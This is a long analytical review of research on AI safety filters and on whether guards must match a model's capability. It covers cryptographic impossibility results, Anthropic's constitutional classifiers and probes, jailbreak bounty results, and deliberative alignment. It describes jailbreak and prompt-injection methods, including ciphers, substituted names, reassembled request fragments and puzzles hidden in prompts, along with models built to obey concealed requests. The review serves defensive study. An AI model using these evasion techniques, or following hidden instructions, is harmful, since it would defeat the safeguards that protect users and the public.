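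Word choices are seldom fifty-fifty. If a word has a 75% chance of appearing, a program can choose it with two coin tosses, but three of the four results lead to that same word, so you can't tell from the word which result occurred. Ball and colleagues solve this by carrying the leftover randomness forward into later word choices.

The rest of the proof is by contradiction. If a fast filter could tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, it could also tell the puzzle's digits from random ones. But the puzzle is designed so that nobody can do that much faster than they can solve it. So a fast filter must let the hidden requests through or block innocent prompts too.

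Under the theorem, there is some number ε below 1 such that a filter fails if it takes many fewer than t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model takes. If t is one million and ε is ½, for example, t^ε is one thousand, though the theorem does not fix ε at ½. The theorem covers filters that are far faster than the model, but it does not show that a slightly faster one, taking 900,000 steps, would fail.

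The revised paper nevertheless concludes that safety resources must match or exceed capability resources, and that "this resource parity is essential". This goes beyond the theorem, which concerns the time available to check one prompt, not the size of a safety budget. In this construction, a filter with as much time as the model could follow the same decoding steps and catch the request.

### Filters with more time than the model

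Ball and colleagues proved that an output filter can fail even with more computing time than the model, although having the answer as well as the prompt should make filtering easier.

In this theorem, the model hides the puzzle in its answer. It can do this quickly because it uses the maker's shortcut, while anyone else has to do all the squarings. The harm occurs when someone or something in the outside world finishes the squarings.

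Suppose the bookshop's chatbot takes ten seconds to write a reading list whose word choices encode a puzzle that hides the murderer's name. The shop's guard spends ten minutes on each answer, 60 times as long as the chatbot, and finds an ordinary reading list. A customer runs a computer for a month to solve the puzzle and gets the name.

This counts against the idea that parity with the model is enough for a guard to work. The guard has more computing time than the chatbot, but it fails because it has less than the customer. Ball and colleagues also conclude that output filters fail if they are computationally weaker than the people or systems that use the answer. A company can set its guard's running time in proportion to its own model's, but it can't know how long a customer will spend on an answer.

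The proof relies on an unusual treatment of harm. In the formal version, the measure of harm may take exponential time to compute, far longer than any real customer could spend, although Ball and colleagues note that a smaller puzzle would also work. They also construct a new measure of harm together with the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that the new measure can therefore count an answer as harmful even if the prompt was innocent and the original measure treated it as benign.

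The theorem concerns harm that becomes apparent only after more work, such as decoding the answer or following a plan to its consequences. It therefore does not show that filters must fail for a fixed, ordinary definition of harm. Ball and colleagues agree that a filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in the text of an answer, as it would be in plain instructions for making a bomb.

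### Models that cooperate with the attacker

Two more theorems in the 2025 version prove that an attacker can defeat stronger prompt filters, including ones with more time than the model, if the model helps the attacker in advance.

| Method of hiding | What the model must do | Filters that fail | Cryptographic assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle in the prompt | Unlock and obey hidden requests | Those much faster than the model | Repeated squaring has no fast shortcut without the primes |
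| Secret key shared by attacker and model | Share the key, then decrypt and obey | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions exist |
| Model's public key | Publish a key, then decrypt and obey | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption exists |
| Time-lock puzzle in the answer | Hide harmful content in its answers | Even some slower than the model | Repeated squaring has no fast shortcut without the primes |

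Polynomial time is the usual theoretical limit on feasible computation. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers widely assume that they exist. The assumption about repeated squaring is also supported by decades of experience but has not been proved, and a large quantum computer could break the puzzle based on it. Other time-lock puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether their theorem about prompts works with every such puzzle.

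The time-lock method doesn't require the attacker and the model to share a secret, so any user could exploit such a model. But no ordinary chatbot works the way the method requires. Somebody would have to build a model that looks for hidden requests and follows them. In the detailed 2025 proof, the hidden message is also very short, and the model checks it against a set of harmful prompts it already has.

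### What the filter theorems leave open

The theorems show that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model that a fast filter cannot protect. This does not mean that filters must fail for GPT-6.2 Astra or any other particular model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes a broader claim than the theorems support, stating that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology.

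The existence theorems still matter if a regulator wants a filter that works on every company's model without access to the model's internals, because they rule out a fast filter with that guarantee. A company designing a filter for a model it trained itself does not need a guarantee for all possible models.

Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The attack shows that this can happen, but one case chosen for its outcome is weak evidence of how often it does.

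They also point out that current models will decode a message and act on it when a prompt asks them to. In their experiments, simple codes usually helped prompts get past two small guard models. These results support the claim that guards must be able to read what the model reads. They are weaker evidence about computing time, because a simple letter substitution takes very little time to undo. The guards probably failed because they had not learned to decode such text or did not use that ability, and better training might fix either problem. But if the assumption about squaring is right, no amount of training would let a filter solve a million-step puzzle in a thousand steps.

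A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of judging them. The hidden request depends on exact word choices, so a thorough paraphrase would probably destroy it, even if the filter never noticed it. Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about rewriting filters, using watermarks, which are hidden marks in text that survive certain kinds of editing. If a watermark survives every edit the filter may make, an attacker can use it to trigger a model that shares the watermark's secret key. But Ball and colleagues acknowledge that no current watermark survives all edits, so the theorem does not rule out filters that rewrite more freely.

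Other impossibility claims rely on requiring perfection, but a classifier can be very useful without being perfect. *Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) argues that a perfect jailbreak classifier is impossible, and that a weaker model can't consistently detect whether a stronger one has been jailbroken. The argument depends on there being no fixed, deterministic definition of alignment. This assumption is reasonable for a general chatbot, but less so for a guard with a written list of forbidden biology topics.

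Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine the two arguments in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. If safety training only makes harmful answers less likely, and a filter with limited computing power can't catch them all, some harm will remain. They tested this by putting filters around several models and letting the filters use more and more queries. The measured rate of harmful answers fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter.

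The experiment is weak evidence that the rate of harmful answers has a lasting minimum above zero, because Dutt and colleagues used keywords to decide which answers were harmful. If a keyword check wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, the measured rate will level off near 2% even when every answer is safe. Their theoretical point is sounder, but the remaining probability of a harmful answer may be too small to matter.

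### The dilemma of an equally capable guard

A guard as powerful as the model might catch what fast filters miss, but Ball and colleagues object that such a guard would itself need aligning and would make the untrusted model redundant.

Ball and colleagues direct this argument at the goal-free guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed. They expect the guardrail would need about as much computing power to run as the system it guards. The proposal also uses one goal-free system to check experiments that another suggests. Ball and colleagues see no clear need for this checker if the design makes such systems trustworthy. If it does not, their output theorem suggests that even a more powerful checker could miss some dangers.

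However, the dilemma treats computing time and general ability as the same thing. Squaring a number a million times can take a long time, but a few lines of code can do it. Similarly, a guard that spends as long as the model on each prompt could be a simple program that tries many ways of decoding the text and passes the results to a classifier. Its owner would have to check that it worked but would not have to worry about its goals, and it could not replace the chatbot.

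A guard with the same general ability as the model does not necessarily make the model redundant. A company may want an agent that books flights or runs experiments, while the guard only returns a probability of harm. Ball and colleagues doubt that these roles can always be separated, because sometimes carrying out an action may be the only way to find out how harmful it is. This limits what the guard can predict, but it would limit the untrusted agent too, so it is no reason to do without the guard.

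Cost is a more practical objection. If the guard costs as much to run as the model, checking every request doubles the cost of each answer. A company could save money by having a small filter send only suspicious prompts to the large guard. But the prompt theorem covers fast filters of this kind, so the small filter would not flag a well-hidden request, and the large guard would never check it.

The theorems also do not cover filters that can read the model's internals, because they assume a filter sees only prompts and answers. Once a model has unlocked a hidden request, the request exists in some form in the model's activity, and a small classifier reading that activity would not have to repeat the million squarings. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires this kind of access, but their proofs do not guarantee that a small classifier would recognise the request.

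## How well less capable classifiers protect more capable models

Anthropic's classifiers offer a practical test of strict parity, the claim that a classifier cannot protect a model more capable than itself. Anthropic has built some classifiers from the protected model and others from smaller models, and has paid people to attack both kinds. If strict parity were right, the classifiers built from smaller models should have failed badly.

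### Training a guard from written rules

Sharma and colleagues begin with a constitution, a plain-language list of what a classifier should block and what it should allow. Their constitution for chemical weapons puts purifying restricted chemicals on one side and explaining school chemistry on the other. They turn the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A model with no training in refusal writes requests covering every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers.
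2. A second model removes examples in which the first one refused anyway.
3. Language models and other software vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt, adding known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and answers, so that the data also covers everyday use.

The third step deals with narrow coverage directly, because a program can put every example into many forms.

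Including examples generated from the harmless rules also improved detection of attacks by more than 40%. A company sets a classifier's blocking threshold according to how many harmless requests it is willing to block, so a classifier that confuses harmless requests with attacks needs a more lenient threshold and misses more attacks.

The input classifier, which checks prompts, also learns to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the code contains. Its instructions are to flag any conversation that is completely unintelligible. Both rules apply the idea that a guard should block whatever it cannot read.

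The output classifier updates its estimate of harm at each token. During training, the estimate after T tokens is

p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T) + ω · max σ(z_t), taken over earlier tokens t

Here z is the classifier's raw score at a token, σ converts the score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first the formula uses each token's score by itself, which keeps training stable. Later it uses the highest score so far, because a system that has stopped an answer cannot undo the decision.

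Sharma and colleagues also found that a classifier worked best when they started from a model that had only been pretrained. Earlier safety training seemed to make the classifier worse, perhaps because it had taught the model a different definition of harm, such as treating every mention of explosives as dangerous. A classifier can thus have a pretrained model's broad abilities without safety training, which might reduce the blind spots it shares with the model it protects.

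### A guard as capable as the model

The first system met the parity requirement for general ability, because Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers protected. The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

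None of the 113 reports contained a universal jailbreak. None had answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model gives. At full detail, the best report had answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

The more successful participants often exploited the grading. Some reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. One apparently complete success relied on a software bug that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

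To see which safeguard was doing the work, the researchers ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even without protection, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. Safety training made little difference to these prompts, but the classifiers stopped nearly all the remaining attacks.

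However, the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Sharma and colleagues had set its thresholds to favor robustness and accepted the false alarms. Because the system blocked so many harmless requests, the result does not show that the guard's ability stopped the attackers.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also needs a qualification, because Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers had found one. That jailbreak may have come from a public demonstration held after the paper's results, from 3 to 10 February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025).

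### A smaller guard for a larger model

Anthropic's Haiku models are smaller and less capable than its Sonnet models. For their next system, Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to protect a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also wrote more rules describing harmless content, reset the thresholds and added ways of varying the examples.

They tested this guard with automated attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The main test used 5,681 attempts built from techniques and transformations left out of the guard's training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Sonnet with safety training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The 86% is high partly because the researchers had discarded attacks that failed even on an unrestricted model. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

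The drawbacks were much smaller than before. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

Two comparisons count against strict parity. In the first, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the classifier, without special training, and prompted it with simple instructions, step-by-step reasoning, or 32 worked examples. The trained Haiku guard stopped more attacks than any of these, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. A specially trained guard can therefore outperform a more capable model that is only prompted.

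The second comparison used Haiku-based classifiers trained on the broader set of weapons rules from the public contest. On the sampled contest prompts, they did at least as well as the original Sonnet-based classifier, while refusing about 1.74% of ordinary traffic instead of 44%. The comparison favours the smaller classifiers because participants had designed their attacks against the larger one. Still, better data and thresholds evidently made up for their smaller size.

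### Five sizes of guard

In these comparisons, the classifiers differed in training as well as size. Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of size more cleanly by training classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data with the same settings. At the same false-alarm rate, larger classifiers caught more attacks. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

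This supports graded parity, in which protection improves as the guard becomes more capable but doesn't collapse when the guard is less capable than the model. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has 100 billion parameters, and the shop can choose a guard with 5, 20 or 100 billion. Strict parity implies that only the largest will work, whereas graded parity implies that each step up will catch more customers trying to get a murderer's name. Under graded parity, the shop has to decide how much each improvement is worth.

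More training data also raised detection by Haiku-sized classifiers, and more kinds of transformation generally did too. A developer can therefore partly make up for a classifier's smaller size with broader training.

The test varied the guard but not the model behind it. It shows that a more capable guard works better, which would probably be true whatever model it protected. To show that the capability gap between guard and model matters, an experiment would also have to use the same guard on increasingly capable models.

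False alarms on chemistry questions are more direct evidence of a lack of ability. The Haiku guard wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Among guards that caught the same share of attacks, the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry. A guard with a limited grasp of chemistry has trouble telling an advanced harmless question from a dangerous one. In this case, the lack of ability harms legitimate chemists more than it helps attackers.

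Tests of other companies' guards give a less tidy picture. Young found that the smaller guard was more accurate in two families:

| Family | Smaller guard | Larger guard |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 62.4% (2 billion parameters) | 54.7% (9 billion) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9% (1 billion) | 48.4% (8 billion) |

These figures don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's. Guards in the same family may differ in training as well as size, and overall accuracy depends on each guard's threshold, whereas Sharma and colleagues held the false-alarm rate constant. Young also found that all ten guards he tested did worse on new prompts than on public test sets. The drop ranged from 6.3 percentage points for a Granite guard with 5 billion parameters to 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the highest overall accuracy. He used only 145 new prompts, but the results suggest that a guard's size doesn't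 make up for training that generalizes poorly.

The kind of mistake a guard makes may also change with its size. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), translating requests made some guards miss more attacks and others block more harmless actions. Every significant loss of detection occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Guards with 12 billion or more, when translation affected them significantly, blocked more harmless actions instead, but so did several small guards. The pattern still fits graded parity, because a guard that interprets a request poorly may miss the signs of an attack.

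### Answers that only make sense beside the prompt

Anthropic's first two systems checked replies without the prompts that produced them, a weakness that had little to do with size. Suppose a customer tells the bookshop's chatbot to call each character by the name of a flower, then asks who the murderer is. The chatbot replies that the tulip did it. Even a guard with extensive knowledge of detective novels would miss the spoiler if it read only the reply, because the reply looks like a harmless remark about a tulip.

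*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attacks of this kind at Anthropic. Some made the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so the answer was hard to interpret without the prompt. Others scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, such as computer code, and had the model reassemble them. The input then contained no complete request for the input classifier to recognize.

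The attacks made the answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the difference between those two scores worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find versions that degraded the answers less.

They addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. They reused their existing input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, with no extra training. They then offered rewards for jailbreaks against the old and new designs, and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

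| Design | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Rate per 100,000 queries | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28 |

The exchange classifier halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, although the number found was small. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each discovery was independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Other evidence also favours it. Four attacks on the old design got at least half-detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did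 so, and it took 100 hours.

Extra information, rather than extra ability, probably explains most of the improvement, since nobody retrained the classifier. However, the old design checked answers with a model smaller than Haiku, so the change also put a more capable model on that task.

The protected models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they think a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifier. That reasoning is nearly circular as evidence about parity, since parity is the claim that the model's ability matters too. But if the model's ability did matter, the new Haiku guard should have been at a disadvantage, because it protected Opus 4, the more capable of the two models. It did better despite the wider capability gap between it and the model it protected.

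### A small guard that calls in a larger one

Reading every answer with a Haiku-sized model raised the cost of the safeguards by half. Cunningham and colleagues reduced that cost with a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

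The larger classifier came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller one was about a third of its size and cost. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 77% of that total because it processes everything, even though it uses less compute per input. Together with more efficient software and newer models, the cascade cut the compute needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4.

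A cascade fails if either stage misses an attack. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second blocks 95% of those, the system stops about 93%. The researchers therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests. In the contest, the cascade had almost the same rate of serious vulnerabilities as the exchange classifier, though its second stage was also a newer model.

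No single attack in the contest got the cascade to answer all eight questions in full detail. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. AISI's experts had similar success with every system they tested. Prize contests can therefore miss weaknesses that more skilled or better-equipped attackers find.

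### Blocking more when the model improves

In 2026 Anthropic used smaller classifiers to guard a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company widened its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The extreme case was biology, where the classifiers initially blocked almost every question and the system passed blocked questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. This reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Requests in areas such as virology and toxicology still went to the less capable model.

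A classifier that blocks a whole subject only needs to recognize that subject. Judging which requests within it are dangerous takes more knowledge or more detailed training. Anthropic began by blocking whole subjects and moved toward judging individual requests as its rules and data improved.

Anthropic took the same approach to its safeguards against cyberattacks. It sorts requests into four groups, from clearly malicious work such as writing ransomware to ordinary tasks such as fixing known flaws. It aims to block the two most dangerous groups and also blocks a large share of the third as a safety margin. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider margin because the model was more capable in this field. The classifiers blocked so much that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same on cybersecurity tests as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that handles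 blocked requests.

This could mean that a classifier must raise more false alarms to compensate as it falls further behind its model. But each missed attack also does more harm when the model is more capable, which would justify a wider safety margin even if the classifier were as capable as the model. Anthropic's account does not separate the two reasons.

The classifiers protected Fable 5 well, though not perfectly. SC Media reports that a public contest to jailbreak the model, with about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for particular tasks. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a technique that made the model identify software flaws Anthropic had meant it not to look for. Less capable models could find the same flaws, so the practical harm was small. A retrained classifier blocked the technique more than 99%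 of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. By September, Anthropic described its safeguards against cyber misuse as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to jailbreak.

### Which failures a more capable guard would fix

Claude Opus 4.5 can decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5, the basis of Anthropic's recent classifiers, cannot. Ciphers therefore directly test whether a guard must be able to read what the model reads. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, the majority of them ciphers, almost never got past the deployed classifier, although ciphers should have worked reliably if the guard had to decode a message to block it. Training the guard to block codes seems to have made up for much of the gap in ability.

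A few complex ciphers still got past the guard more than half the time. A more capable guard might have decoded them or recognized them as codes. More training on unusual codes might also have worked, but the experiment does not show which would have worked better.

Other failures are harder to blame on a lack of ability. One plain-language method that targeted the classifier itself evaded it 84% of the time on two of the three models Anthropic protected this way. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time. Neither method hid the question in a cipher, so the classifier could presumably read it. A classifier as capable as the model might resist such attacks better, but it might still be vulnerable, because an attacker can search for the mistakes of any classifier that reveals whether it has blocked a request.

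Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers run independently of the model, so persuading the model to comply does not switch them off. A separate guard can therefore stop some attacks that exploit competing objectives in the model, even if the guard is much less capable than the model.

Strict parity is thus not necessary to greatly reduce successful attacks. It might still be needed to cover every possible attack, as Wei and colleagues proposed. None of Anthropic's smaller guards stopped every attack, but neither did the guard built from the protected model, even though it refused 44% of ordinary traffic. The smaller guards' failures therefore do not show that parity would have prevented them.

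There is also little evidence about very large capability gaps, where the model might be able to follow hidden instructions in a message that looks ordinary to the guard.

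## Ways to match safety to capability

Anthropic has to retrain its smaller guard models when the protected model learns to read something they can't. To avoid this repeated retraining, a developer can try to build safety on the model's own abilities, so that safety and capability improve together. Researchers have tried reading the model's internal activity, training the model to reason about written rules, and teaching safety at earlier stages of training. Others remove dangerous knowledge from the model, so that it reveals less when it fails to refuse.

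### Reading the model's own activity

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the lists of numbers that a model's layers compute at each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W is the probe's weights and b is a constant. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which σ converts to 82%.

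A separate guard has to decode a disguised request by itself, but a probe can rely on the protected model's processing. That model must work out what the request means in order to answer it, which leaves traces in its activations. If a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot in Welsh verse who the murderer is, a guard that can't process Welsh misses the request, while a probe may detect the same activation pattern as it would for the question in English. If the shop buys a chatbot that understands more languages, a probe on that chatbot can benefit without being any more complex.

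A probe can detect harm in an unfamiliar form only if the model represents that harm much as it does in the probe's training examples. A probe can therefore help when a model represents the harm but answers anyway, which Swain and Dutta's results suggest happens with reworded requests. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained often failed on jailbreak methods absent from their training data, though their task was to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, not to recognize a harmful exchange.

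Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They had one label for each whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges may begin with the same paragraph before one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards predicting a 50% chance of harm throughout that paragraph, even though it is harmless.

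They made two changes to the training. The first averages the raw score z over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is −1.4, or a 20% probability of harm. Without averaging, that token would give a probability above 99.9% and could block a harmless answer. In use, the system keeps a running average instead, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

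The second change gives each token a weight in training that depends on its averaged score:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all tokens s

With τ set to 1, as in the experiments, a token scoring 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, as long as it gives a high score once the harm appears. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can end the answer. Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

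The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had left out of the training data. They set every guard to refuse 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which beat the smallest separate classifier and almost matched the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

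Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers, so they probably shared fewer blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the combinations look better than they are. But equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

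Probes also need very little extra computation, because they use activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

### The production system

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that uses a probe as its first stage. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

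final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a December 2025 test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%, or one in 2,000. That rate is far below the earlier Haiku-based guard's 0.38% but slightly above the 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The new system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads prompt and answer together, and about one-eighth of the cascade's.

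Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the system. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight weapons questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. This was the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of any design, but one finding is too little evidence to conclude that the probe made the system safer. If the new system had been as vulnerable as the cascade, red-teamers would have found 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, and one or none about half the time. The evidence that the probe cut costs without weakening protection is much stronger.

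The main objection to probes is that they can use the model's understanding of a request but still need a definition of harm from elsewhere. In the experiment on Sonnet 4, the probe was trained on labels from another Claude-based classifier, and labels taken directly from the synthetic data worked about as well. In both cases, the examples reflected Anthropic's written rules about weapons, so a probe trained on them can't be expected to detect a kind of harm that the rules leave out. Probes also don't protect an open model such as Beam from misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the probe.

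### Reasoning about written rules

A model can also judge a request itself before answering. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 to train models to do this. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) blamed many safety failures on earlier training, which made models respond at once, however difficult the case, and infer the rules from labelled examples instead of learning them directly.

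Reflection's procedure for Beam is much the same as OpenAI's. A model answers prompts with the rules in its context, a judge filters the answers, and the model then trains on those that pass, without the rules. OpenAI starts from a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and keeps the references to the rules in the reasoning, whereas Reflection rewrites them. In reinforcement learning, a judge that can read the rules rewards good answers.

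Nobody has to write or label answers by hand. Guan and colleagues consider this important for keeping safety matched to capability, because as a model improves, fewer people are qualified to label its answers.

The method could also narrow the coverage gap, since a model that decodes a request can then apply rules it learned in plain language. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked o1 in ROT13 how to take payments that the police could not trace, and told it not to print the decoded message. The model decoded the request letter by letter, compared it with the policy on helping people break the law, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

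One example shows only that this can happen. Guan and colleagues also tested prompts in codes and foreign languages that they had left out of the safety training, and they report strong generalization to unfamiliar safety problems. This test is more informative than the 2023 Base64 experiments because the developers knew what their safety data contained. It suggests that a model that can translate a request and knows the rule doesn't need to see refusals in every code or language.

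The method still fails when the model understands a request but misjudges it, as o1-preview often did with past-tense questions. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks designed for models that don't deliberate. He expected attackers to develop new ones aimed at the reasoning.

### How much reasoning time helps

If reasoning protects a model, more reasoning should protect it better. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini without training either model against the attacks. In one test, they gave the model an arithmetic problem and told it to ignore a marked passage. The attacker could put almost anything in that passage to try to make the model give a particular answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model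 had to answer a question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions.

In many of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Sometimes it rose at first, because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

More reasoning did not reliably help with harmful requests under realistic policies. These policies leave room for interpretation, and an automated attacker often found wording for which answering was not clearly a violation. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying a law. More time helps the judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not remove loopholes. They list four things a model needs to respond safely under attack:

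- It must be able to tell instructions from other material in the prompt.
- Somebody must have written safety rules.
- The model must know those rules.
- It must be able to apply them to cases unlike those in its training.

Their results concern only the ability to apply rules to unfamiliar cases. They also describe an attack meant to make the model think less.

Extra reasoning did little to protect a version of o1 against manipulated images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that one set of these images fooled the model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning tested. They propose that reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attack resemble its training data.

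The researchers tested this on three image-reading models with different amounts of training against attacks. The attacker adjusted an image's pixels to make the model repeat an insult written in the picture, and the researchers measured how unlikely the model still was to repeat it after 300 steps. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image.

| Model's earlier training against attacks | Resistance without the instruction | Resistance with the instruction |
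|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model that already resisted such attacks well. In another test, a reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers retrained the part that processes images. Reasoning therefore seems to build on earlier training rather than replace it.

This is less discouraging for the coverage gap than it may seem, because the altered images stopped the weaker models from following instructions properly. The gap consists of forms that a model handles well, so the model can reason about requests written in them.

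Reasoning can create a new risk if attackers can see it. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust when it was hidden, but consistently made them less robust when it was visible. A model may write out harmful details while deciding whether to refuse. If each step had a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, independently of the others, the chance of this happening at least once in 1,000 steps would be 63%. A company can hide the reasoning of a model it hosts, but people who run an open model can read everything it writes.

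### What smaller models keep from before

OpenAI applied deliberative alignment to its own large models. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied smaller models that learn from the reasoning of other models. They paired seven teacher models with six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but their students were not consistently safer.

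The students also kept unsafe habits. When Pathmanathan and Huang took eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer at first drew a safe one more than half the time. In the unsafe answers, the student's activity was closer to that of the same model before this training. They measured closeness at the last token of the answer:

similarity = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖)

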